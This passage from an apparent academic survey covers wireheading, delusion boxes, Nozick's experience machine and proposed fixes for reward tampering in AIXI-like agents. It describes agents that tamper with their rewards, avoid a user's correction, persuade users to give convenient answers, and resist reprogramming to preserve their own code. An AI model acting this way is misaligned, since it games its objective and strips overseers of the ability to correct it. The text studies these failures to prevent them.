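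Ring and Orseau suggested in 2011 that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would avoid the problem of the box, but it wouldn't do most of the things people want machines to do. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to make coffee once it knew how coffee behaves. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility is too specialised to help with the variety of agents people will want to build. Orseau told MIRI that he wasn't completely sure, but that knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility an agent can't fake. Hibbard tries to find another by defining utility on the agent's model of the world, a proposal discussed in a later section.

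### Is the agent deluded?

Unlike a deluded person, the reward-maximising agent doesn't need to believe anything false to use the box. It wrote the program, its history records that it did so, and it correctly predicts a reward of 1 at every step. Since it can leave its camera images unchanged, it may know the inner world as well as it did before. Ring and Orseau write that from its own point of view the agent is "just doing its job". They compare it to a human drug user, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

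The goal-seeking robot is a better candidate for delusion, because it sees a picture of coffee that isn't there. But it has no reason to conclude that a cup is on the desk. Any environment that fits its history must include a reason why it saw a cup just after it told the box to draw one, and the obvious explanation is that the box works. The robot is ignorant rather than mistaken, because it has stopped finding out what is on the desk. It could become deluded if it forgot that it had programmed the box, but Ring and Orseau's agents remember everything.

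In all of Orseau's examples of self-delusion, the agent gets its utility without doing what its designers had in mind. The designers made the mistake, by specifying a reward, an image or an improbable history when they meant a finished task or real knowledge. "Delusion" could instead describe observations that no longer carry information about the world, but that fits only the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker. The reward-maximiser's images can all be genuine, and so is the static that the knowledge-seeker watches on the television.

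By Ring and Orseau's definitions, all four agents behave as designed, including the knowledge-seeker that keeps watching static, although Ring and Orseau say that only the knowledge-seeker does. The knowledge-seeker differs from the other three in that its utility function measures roughly what its designers want, and the 2013 repair made the match closer.

Learning the truth might lead a deluded person to give up the delusion, but it would give AIXI even more reason to use the box. Convincing evidence that the box exists and that its rewards have nothing to do with the task would raise $p$ towards 1.

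## Nozick's experience machine: would people use the box?

Philosophers asked a similar question about people long before anyone asked it about AIXI. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you are really writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and come out briefly between sessions to choose more. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

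Nozick thought we would not use the machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine confines us to a world that people have made, without contact with any deeper reality. He also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results we would have produced ourselves. He didn't think that would satisfy us either, because such machines would live our lives for us.

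In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice permanent and added that you would forget having made it, so that the knowledge couldn't spoil your pleasure. He also described a man whose wife, children and admirers secretly despise him. The man is happy and believes that they love him, but he also wants it "to be so". Nozick didn't object to a short visit to the machine. He asked whether a whole life there could be as good as any other if it felt good enough.

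### The argument against hedonism

Nozick's target was the view that only mental states matter to how well a life goes. The best-known version is hedonism, on which pleasure and pain alone make a life better or worse for the person living it. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who surveys the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, thinks the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation:

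1. Hedonism implies that contact with reality is not good for anyone in itself.
2. The great majority of reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality to the machine.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

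Step 4 does not follow deductively, because most people might value something that isn't worth valuing. But most of the recent dispute concerns steps 2 and 3, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) single out as the ones that surveys have put in doubt.

### Would you leave the machine?

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it once they learn they are inside. Felipe De Brigard published a test of this in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they want to be unplugged.

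When De Brigard gave no details of the life outside, 54% chose to leave the machine. That fell to 13% when the real life was in a maximum security prison, and was 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an unreasonable attachment of this kind status quo bias.

Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia entry cites only the 13%, which exaggerates the effect, since people have other reasons to avoid a prison. De Brigard also reversed the bias instead of removing it, because people who prefer whatever life they already have will want to stay in the machine once they are in it.

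Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it. He surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, and each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 84% preferred reality. Another 77 read about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine, including nearly all of his most enjoyable moments. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will forget that he chose. Of these students, 54.5% thought the machine would be best for him.

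Support for the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the rise to removing other distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the two lives. Even if the last two changes worked entirely by reducing status quo bias, they would account for only 24 of the 40 points.

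### How much is reality worth?

A majority for the machine doesn't show that reality is worth nothing to people. Suppose the machine offers a gain in pleasure of $g$, and contact with reality is worth $R$ on the same scale. Someone who weighs the two will choose the machine when

$$g>R$$

A hedonist has $R=0$, but anyone with a positive $R$ will also choose the machine if the gain is large enough, and for Boris it is very large. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, makes this objection and supports it with De Brigard's own results. Far more people stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco, as one would expect if they cared about both pleasure and reality.

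Rowland then set $g$ to zero by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. He gave this version to 81 people recruited online, and 73 chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Buscicchi considers this study badly flawed because it gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this complaint and had asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. Buscicchi's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism gives a 1% chance to the view that reality has some value $R$, so reality has an expected value of $0.01R$ for them, and they should choose it when the two lives are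 otherwise equal. Rowland's result could therefore come from people who are almost hedonists.

Together, the surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that a much happier life can outweigh it for about half of them.

Part of that weight may come from people's relationships with others. The philosopher Basil Smith had objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine. Weijers followed this up with two online surveys. In one, 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. The other asked 101 people to imagine that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% would accept. In that scenario, staying outside would not preserve their real relationships, so they had less reason to choose reality. Nozick had expected something like this, writing that a machine might be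 less objectionable if everyone you care about shared the same illusion.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked participants about Nozick's machine and two pills. Only 29% would use the machine, but 53% would take an "experience pill", which, according to the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), works much like the machine but lets the user remain in the world. The other pill improves a person's abilities without changing their perception of reality. Buscicchi argues that the experience pill poses a different question from Nozick's, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and gives up only feelings that fit the situation.

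### Three hedonist replies

Status quo bias is the hedonists' best-supported reply, but Rowland's result limits how much it can explain. Boris has no settled life to keep, and people still preferred reality for him when it wouldn't reduce his pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral judgment affects such comparisons, since a real life helps others and a simulated one doesn't. Rowland told his participants to ignore effects on other people, though some may not have been able to.

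Another reply is that people doubt the machine would work as promised. They worry that it will break down or that the pleasures will be disappointing. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had disregarded the terms of the story in some such way. Leaving them out reduces the refusals from 66 to about 44, against 13 people who would plug in, so a large majority still prefers reality. Philosophers did no better in Guido Löhr's 2018 study, where 46% of those who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople.

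Hedonists also argue that people want contact with reality because it has usually been useful to them. In a 2000 version of this argument, Matthew Silverstein held that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so even a preference for reality over the machine comes from pursuing pleasure. Buscicchi answers that the thought experiment challenges this very premise. If people knowingly turn down the more pleasant life, a defender of the premise has to suppose that they are seeking pleasure unconsciously, and nobody has shown that they are. Buscicchi does accept a weaker version, in which the immediate distress of plugging in puts some people off.

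In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these users have other people for company, so their case fits Weijers's results about relationships at least as well.

These surveys all ask about imaginary choices, but an experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists register their trials in advance, uses real money. Participants decide on behalf of a man called Alex, who will receive two economics books with handwritten notes to him from their authors. Alex would prefer genuine notes to forged ones, but he could never tell the difference. Participants say how much of a surprise bonus he should lose to get genuine notes, including when nobody will tell him which he got. Anyone who would take even a dollar from him in that case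 is treating genuine notes as better for him, even though he will never know he has them. The registry entry contains no results.

### The machine and the delusion box

AIXI would not take a cent from Alex, because genuine and forged notes that look the same would bring it the same reward. In the inequality above, AIXI has $R=0$ with certainty. If the delusion box gave exactly as much reward as honest work, AIXI would be indifferent between them, whereas nine out of ten of Rowland's participants chose reality. AIXI's rewards are numbers, and nothing in the theory implies that they feel pleasant, but they play the role in its decisions that hedonists give to pleasure in a good life.

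The two devices differ in several other ways:

| | Nozick's user (1989 version) | Reward-maximising agent with a delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| What the device replaces | Every experience | The reward; the camera images can stay genuine |
| Memory of the choice | The user forgets it | The history records it |
| Beliefs afterwards | Mostly false | Can all be true |
| Contact with the world | None | The agent still acts on it and can still observe it |
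| Leaving | The choice is for life | The agent can reprogram the box at any step |

Nozick's user has to forget being in the machine because a person's pleasure often depends on what they believe. Winning a prize, for example, is a pleasure only while you think you have won it. AIXI's reward doesn't depend on its beliefs in this way. A reward of 1 counts as 1 even when AIXI knows it set the number itself, so it would gain nothing by forgetting.

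The experience pill is therefore a closer match for the reward-maximiser than the machine is. Like the reward-maximiser's use of the box, the pill changes only how good things seem and leaves the user's view of the world intact. Slightly more than half of Hindriks and Douven's participants would take it, but they might expect to go on caring for their families and doing their jobs afterwards, whereas AIXI would have no reason to continue its task.

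In that respect it resembles someone attached to a device that Inglis described in 2021, which supplies a constant high like heroin's but no simulated life. Only 5.3% of the participants, at a Chinese university, said yes when asked whether a future with every sentient being on such a device would be a good one to aim for. The question was about everyone's future, so the figure doesn't show how many would use the device themselves.

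Nozick's original machine is a closer match for the goal-seeking robot and its picture of coffee, although Nozick's user believes they are really writing a novel, while the robot has no reason to believe the coffee is real.

### What people can teach us about AIXI

People learn about the world only through their senses, just as AIXI learns only through its percepts. Yet many people refuse the machine, some even though they fully accept that it would work. So an agent can depend on its inputs for all its evidence without valuing only those inputs. The deceived husband can check whether his wife loves him only by what he sees and hears, but what he wants is her love. Hutter's definition makes AIXI's percepts both its evidence and, through the reward, the only thing it values, but nothing about intelligence or learning requires combining these roles.

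Silverstein's theory describes AIXI better than it describes people. AIXI does its tasks only for the reward. A person may first have come to care about friends because their company was pleasant. If that person now refuses a machine that offers imaginary friends, their desire for friends no longer depends on the pleasure that produced it.

We can't infer from the surveys what AIXI would do. AIXI has no status quo bias, and it considers the risk of the machine breaking down only if its evidence gives it reason to. Whether it uses the box depends on the probabilities and rewards in the previous section.

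They also don't show whether its use of the box is a failure. Nozick asked what is good for the person in the tank, and he set aside the effect on everyone else by supposing that nobody needs the user's help. But people build robots because they need help. A convinced hedonist could happily plug in and still be annoyed if the cleaner plugged in too. The owner of the coffee robot doesn't mind if a machine does the living for someone else, and would be delighted with Nozick's result machine as long as it made real coffee.

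## Giving the agent goals about the world

The owner of the coffee robot wants coffee on the desk, but the robot's goal is only to see a picture of coffee. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the state of the world, as far as the agent can infer it, and to use percepts only as evidence about that state. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of agent to the two sides in the debate over Nozick's machine, which an agent that maximises reward would enter and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

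AIXI could keep its programs, their weights and its search through possible futures, and replace only the bracketed rewards with a utility function. This function goes inside the sum over programs because it depends on what happens inside each program as well as on the percepts the program outputs.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard starts from how people judge their own goals. While he was writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were fairly happy. He based this on his mental model because he had no observation of the dogs.

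His agent first has to learn a model. Where AIXI uses a mixture, this agent picks the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$, after allowing for the program's length. The program can behave randomly and can have internal states the agent never sees. If $z$ is a history of those internal states, the utility of $h$ is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The agent considers everything that might be going on behind its observations, and averages the utility of each possibility by its probability.

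The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has one important variable, which we can picture as a switch. The switch stays on or off for four steps, and then a fair coin flip sets it again. At each step the agent guesses whether the switch will be on or off at the next step, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can see the switch, but it can also turn on a delusion box and choose what it sees instead.

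During a training period, the agent experiments with the box by altering its observations for a step or two. When it turns the box off, it finds the switch in the same position as before. Something other than the observations must have stored that position, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch. The designers described the goal in advance as matching "the environment variable that is observed", and this description now refers to that variable.

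An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four, and half the time on the fourth, so it averages $\tfrac34\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=0.875$. If it leaves the box on, it can only guess. An agent that wanted its guess to match what it sees would do best with the box:

| Utility depends on | Watching the switch | Leaving the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| What the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |

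Hibbard's explanation is that such an agent needs accurate estimates of the world to get high utility, and needs genuine observations to make them. This gives the agent only a limited reason to avoid the box, because in the example it needs to look only once every four steps and could leave the box on for the other three without losing utility. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations. He also acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof.

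### Finding the goal in the model

The designers have to specify the goal before the agent has learned the model of the world needed to express it. Hibbard imagines a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designers could supply John Smith's name, address and photographs, and an algorithm would search the learned model for something that matches. Hibbard assumes this algorithm exists. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps searching. If it finds the wrong match, the agent will competently pursue a goal the designers didn't intend.

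A match between a goal and the agent's model can also fail when the model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) notes that an agent may replace its model with a better one in which its goal is no longer well defined. For example, a goal about solid objects needs reinterpreting once the model contains only atoms. With AIXI's mixture, the designers would need a rule that finds the coffee in every program that contains any, however the program represents it. Two programs could also return the same percepts forever even though only one has coffee on the desk. Unlike AIXI, an agent with a goal about coffee would value these programs differently, but it would have only its prior for judging which one it is in.

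Everitt and Hutter found another gap in Hibbard's argument. The delusion box is part of the world, so a full description of the world includes the box's setting. They split each state into an inner state and the box's setting, and showed that the argument works if utility depends only on the inner state. But a utility function could also measure the reward that comes out of the box, which is a function of the world's state too. An agent with that utility function maximises it by using the box.

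### Uncertainty about the right utility function

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't need a finished utility function. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the agent has a set of candidate utility functions $U$ and a probability for each, which depends on its history. It chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid ha)\sum_U P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is a complete history that might follow from it. The agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would have at the end of that future.

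The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can take your sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to your wanting it at either address, and a correct delivery is worth 1. If it picks an address and flies there, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks you first and can reach both addresses, its expected utility is 1, minus any utility lost to the delay. As long as that loss is less than 0.5, maximizing expected utility leads the drone to ask, without anyone having to program it to.

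The designers have to supply $P(U\mid h')$, the rule for what each history implies about the right utility function. Suppose the drone is certain to reach your workplace but has only an even chance of reaching your home. Asking honestly now has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75$. If the rule treats whatever you say as true, the drone can raise this to 1 by persuading you to say "workplace". A rule that accounted for the persuasion would leave the probabilities at one half, so the drone would gain nothing by persuading you.

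Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this becomes a problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning applies Dewey's idea to reward. A person sees the state $s$ and sends the reward $u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the right utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent receives $r$, which may differ if it has tampered with the channel. It has two sets of beliefs: $B$ predicts the rewards it will actually receive, while $C$ covers which utility function is right, and therefore which rewards an honest channel would deliver. The value of an action is

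$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

This alone doesn't help, because the agent becomes an ordinary reward-maximiser again. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions with $u(s)=r$, so its expected utility is always exactly $r$.

In one example, a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. An undecided game is worth 0 under both. The agent loses on purpose and sets its reward to 1. Only the second utility function fits that reward, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose, and the plan has a value of 1.

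Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to consistency-preserving actions. For every state the action might lead to, the two sets of beliefs must agree about the reward:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every }r$$

The plan to lose and tamper fails this test, because $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of one and $C$ gives it one third. For the actions that pass, Everitt and Hutter prove that the formula simplifies to

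$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u)$$

The reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent tries not to lose.

The agent can still learn from rewards. It would learn from an honest loss which utility function is right. The restriction only ensures that its beliefs stay the same on average over the rewards it might get. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking the fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. They compare tampering with the rewards to holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

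The designers have to supply a prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the reward is undistorted, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering. They can calculate such a prior from a few states in which they know the reward is undistorted. In a toy experiment with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two of these states were enough. The reward-maximiser always chose a state that distorted its reward to the maximum of 3, whereas under most settings the restriction left the other agent only states with undistorted rewards.

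The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but doesn't rule tampering out. In an undecided game, for instance, the agent could fix its reward at 0 and still pass the test. Another weakness is the set of candidate utility functions. If it includes one that values the displayed reward itself, no reward can count against that function, because it fits every reward the agent could receive.

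### Rewards that are wrong by accident

Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop this assumption. They imagine a household robot that finds it gets maximum reward in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

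If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. For every world, they construct a mirror world in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption hides the difference. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. For example, a robot that earns 0.9 for baking cakes in one world earns 0.1 for baking them in the other.

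This is unsurprising, since reward that can be corrupted in any way carries no information. The next theorem is more damaging to the idea of using reward as evidence. It assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can't get trapped, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that wants true reward, and treats observed reward only as evidence of it, can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, its worst-case regret can approach 0.99 per step. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior, and that state may be corrupt.

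The robot can't discover the mistake because it observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. It would do better if it could also ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is good. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most $q$ states corrupt the evidence the agent receives there, it can learn the true reward of any state that it can evaluate either

- from at least one state known to be safe, or
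- from more than $2q$ different states.

If one state is corrupt, three sources of information about a given state are enough, because the two correct reports outnumber the false one. If every state has three such sources, the agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

Some kinds of evidence meet these conditions more easily than others. A robot can hear stories about good and bad behavior almost anywhere, and people can evaluate its conduct carefully when it is back in the laboratory. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, is less reliable here because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that always sees a person choosing to stay in a certain state. The person may like it there, or the robot's sensors may fail in that state, and the robot cannot tell which from its observations.

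The designers must know a limit on the number of corrupt states, or know which states are safe. Extra sources don't help if they all make the same mistake, which could happen if the robot has misled the one person who writes all the evaluations. Everitt and colleagues note that the impossibility theorem applies again in that case.

When no other sources are available, they suggest that the agent choose at random among all states with high observed reward. The shower would then be only one of many options. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good ones are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06.

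### Tracing the incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, uses diagrams to find where an incentive to tamper comes from. Arrows in the diagrams show which things can influence which. An agent can have an incentive to change its reward function only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through the reward function, to the reward it maximises.

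In one example, an agent on a grid is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything |
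| Judges the future by its present reward function, and expects later changes to affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended reward function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

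The third agent has no reason to prevent a correction or to cause one. The fourth is a version of Dewey's agent and has the same weakness. It never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's feedback depends on that function, and the designers have to specify this. They might assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

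Another design has the agent estimate what the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent can learn this from experience if the user's behavior is regular enough, but the designers have to supply the policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

An agent could still feed false information to its reward function, as the delusion box does. To prevent this, the four authors return to Hibbard's idea of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs. But the agent could then tamper with the model that holds those beliefs. One model might store 90% confidence that there is coffee on the desk as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changes and the reward function doesn't, an agent rewarded for coffee on the desk will start trying to keep the desk free of it.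 An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no incentive to alter the model. But its reward function still has to read the beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misreads.

### Does the cure require giving up dualism?

An agent can have goals about the world while computing outside it. Alexei, the video game player, could want to rescue a character in the game and have no interest in taping a picture of the rescue to his screen. Hibbard's agent has goals of this kind, and it differs from AIXI only in its utility function. It receives percepts and sends actions in the same way. The delusion box is therefore attractive to AIXI because of its utility function, which a designer could change without putting AIXI's computation into the world.

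The guarantees depend on some of this separation. The 2021 version of the causal analysis lets the agent's actions change its reward function and its model, which is a step away from Hutter's private work tape. But it assumes clear channels for actions and observations, and that the reward function and the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.

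A robot that stores its beliefs in ordinary memory doesn't automatically meet these assumptions, since heat, radiation or another program could alter those beliefs. Hibbard thought it would be useful for an agent to include its own hardware in its model of the world, so that it could predict the effects of changing that hardware.

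## The simpleton gambit and the agent that edits itself

An agent that can predict what a change to its code would do can also decide to make the change. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, gave agents like AIXI this option. They split the agent into its code and an executor. The code is a text, perhaps tens of kilobytes long, stored in the world. The executor is an imaginary machine that runs the code instantly, even if the calculation is infinite. At each step, the code outputs an ordinary action and the code for the next step.

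AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will make all its later choices. Orseau and Ring's agent instead works out what its next code would choose. If $a$ stands for an ordinary action together with new code $c$, its value after history $h$ is

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big]$$

where $h'$ is the history extended by $a$ and $o$, and $\rho$, $w$ and $u$ are the agent's prior, horizon and utility function, as before. The last term contains $c(h')$, the new code's choice, where AIXI would have the best available action. The agent judges the results by its present utility function, even if the new code would discard it.

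This agent never needs to change its code as long as nobody else can see it. Suppose the best policy is to press Left forever. The agent could replace itself with a one-line program that presses Left, but it could also press Left each time and keep the rest of its code in case that policy turns out to be wrong.

### An offer from a trusted scientist

Orseau and Ring imagine that a Nobel Prize winner you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, but also as intelligent as a stone. They call this the simpleton gambit. When the environment can read an agent's code, the agent can't accept the offer just by acting like a fool. It has to replace its code with a program that outputs the same default action at every step.

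The reward-maximising agent accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. Orseau and Ring use the same calculation as for the delusion box, so an agent that earns 0.5 per step accepts once it is more than 2/3 sure.

The gambit is much harder to test than the box. An agent with 1,000 steps left can try a delusion box and lose only one step's reward if nothing happens. If it accepts a false offer from the scientist, it becomes a simpleton that gets no reward and can't change its mind. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step by refusing, and let $p$ be its confidence that the offer is genuine. It should accept only if $1{,}000p>500$, so $p$ must exceed 1/2, whereas 1 in 1,001 was enough for the box.

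The other agents have different reasons to accept:

- The goal-seeking agent accepts if it is more than 50% sure that the operation is the only way to reach its goal. It may come to think so after everything else has failed. The coffee robot would agree if the scientist served coffee only to simpletons.
- The prediction-seeking agent would accept at once if it knew that the operation would make its world easy to predict. It is unclear whether a learning agent would, because by the time it knows enough to believe the offer, it may already predict well.
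- The knowledge-seeking agent accepts if simpletons receive a rich stream of observations and everyone else receives a dull one. It does so once it has learned nearly everything it can from the dull one.

The knowledge-seeker's choice is surprising, since it had no use for the delusion box. An agent as unintelligent as a stone can't understand the rich stream, but the knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on how improbable its history is, not on whether anyone understands it. The later repair, which bases utility on information gain, doesn't obviously help, because that gain is also a function of the history.

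If the offer is genuine, the reward-maximiser makes no mistake by accepting, because its intelligence was useful to it only as a way to get reward. But the gambit causes trouble for Hutter's way of measuring mistakes, which compares a learning agent with an informed agent on the same history. If the learner becomes a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent has to become one too, or their histories would differ. From then on they always choose the same action, so the learner counts as optimal however little reward it gets.

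Orseau and Ring tried a standard in which the informed agent keeps its code. By that standard, no reward-maximising learner is optimal in every environment. A learner that always refuses the offer misses the reward when the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may be stuck with no reward when the offer is false. They found no standard that was free of problems.

### When the environment can write the code

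In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The agent still proposes its next code, but the environment decides what the executor runs. The agent is now mortal in the sense that the environment can replace its code with code that no longer pursues its utility. Unlike death as the end of percepts, this kind of death can leave the machine running, still receiving percepts and sending out actions.

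Ring and Orseau study this with a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, and it gives the next $m$ steps equal weight. Nobody can offer it the simpleton gambit, because the gambit requires an agent to give up its code for a reward, and this agent is rewarded only while its code is unchanged.

Such an agent may not explore thoroughly, even though knowing about dangers helps it avoid them. Suppose that action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent finds this likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, because it already gets the maximum utility from action 1 and another try would probably only waste a step. If the environment later changes and action 0 becomes harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent won't find out.

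Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, under these conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton.
- The simpleton always makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The agent can use the box to change its reward and still receive all the information from the inner world, including the true reward.
- The agent already knows its environment.

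With its original code, the agent sets the box to output 1, so its reward is 1. With the simpleton's code, its reward is 0. Therefore

$$r_t=1\iff c_{t-1}=c_0$$

where $c_0$ is the original code and $c_{t-1}$ is the code that chose the latest action. The right-hand side is the survival agent's condition for getting utility. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they want the same things and make the same choices. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving in the same way, but they don't prove it.

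The reward-maximiser protects whatever code will keep the reward at 1, so it becomes a survival agent only when no code but its own would do so. The condition that the simpleton gets no reward is therefore essential. In the original gambit, the simpleton gets a reward of 1 forever, and the reward-maximiser gives up its code. It would also accept an upgrade that made the box harder for anyone to remove, although the survival agent would refuse it.

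This result is still worrying for the agent's designers, because the agent no longer pursues its task but has a strong incentive to prevent anyone from reprogramming it.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because they have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, and then they can't see danger coming. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate. If pursuing its goal in the world is dangerous, it has another reason to prefer the box. A prediction-seeker has to watch the world to stay safe, but it makes prediction errors while it watches.

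The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to find things out. But it has to keep learning as well as survive, so Ring and Orseau conclude that its behavior can't be reduced to the survival agent's.

### Changing the policy or the goal

In these examples, the environment directly rewards or punishes a change of code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what an agent does when a change matters only through its effect on the agent's later behavior. They considered one agent that can choose its policy for the next step, $\pi_{t+1}$, and another that can choose its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$. Both can make any change at any time, alongside an ordinary action. Changing the utility function also changes the policy indirectly, because the agent's future self will pursue the new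 goal.

What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

$$Q^{\text{he}}(ha)=\mathbb E\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}}(ha)=\mathbb E\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}(ha)=\mathbb E\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

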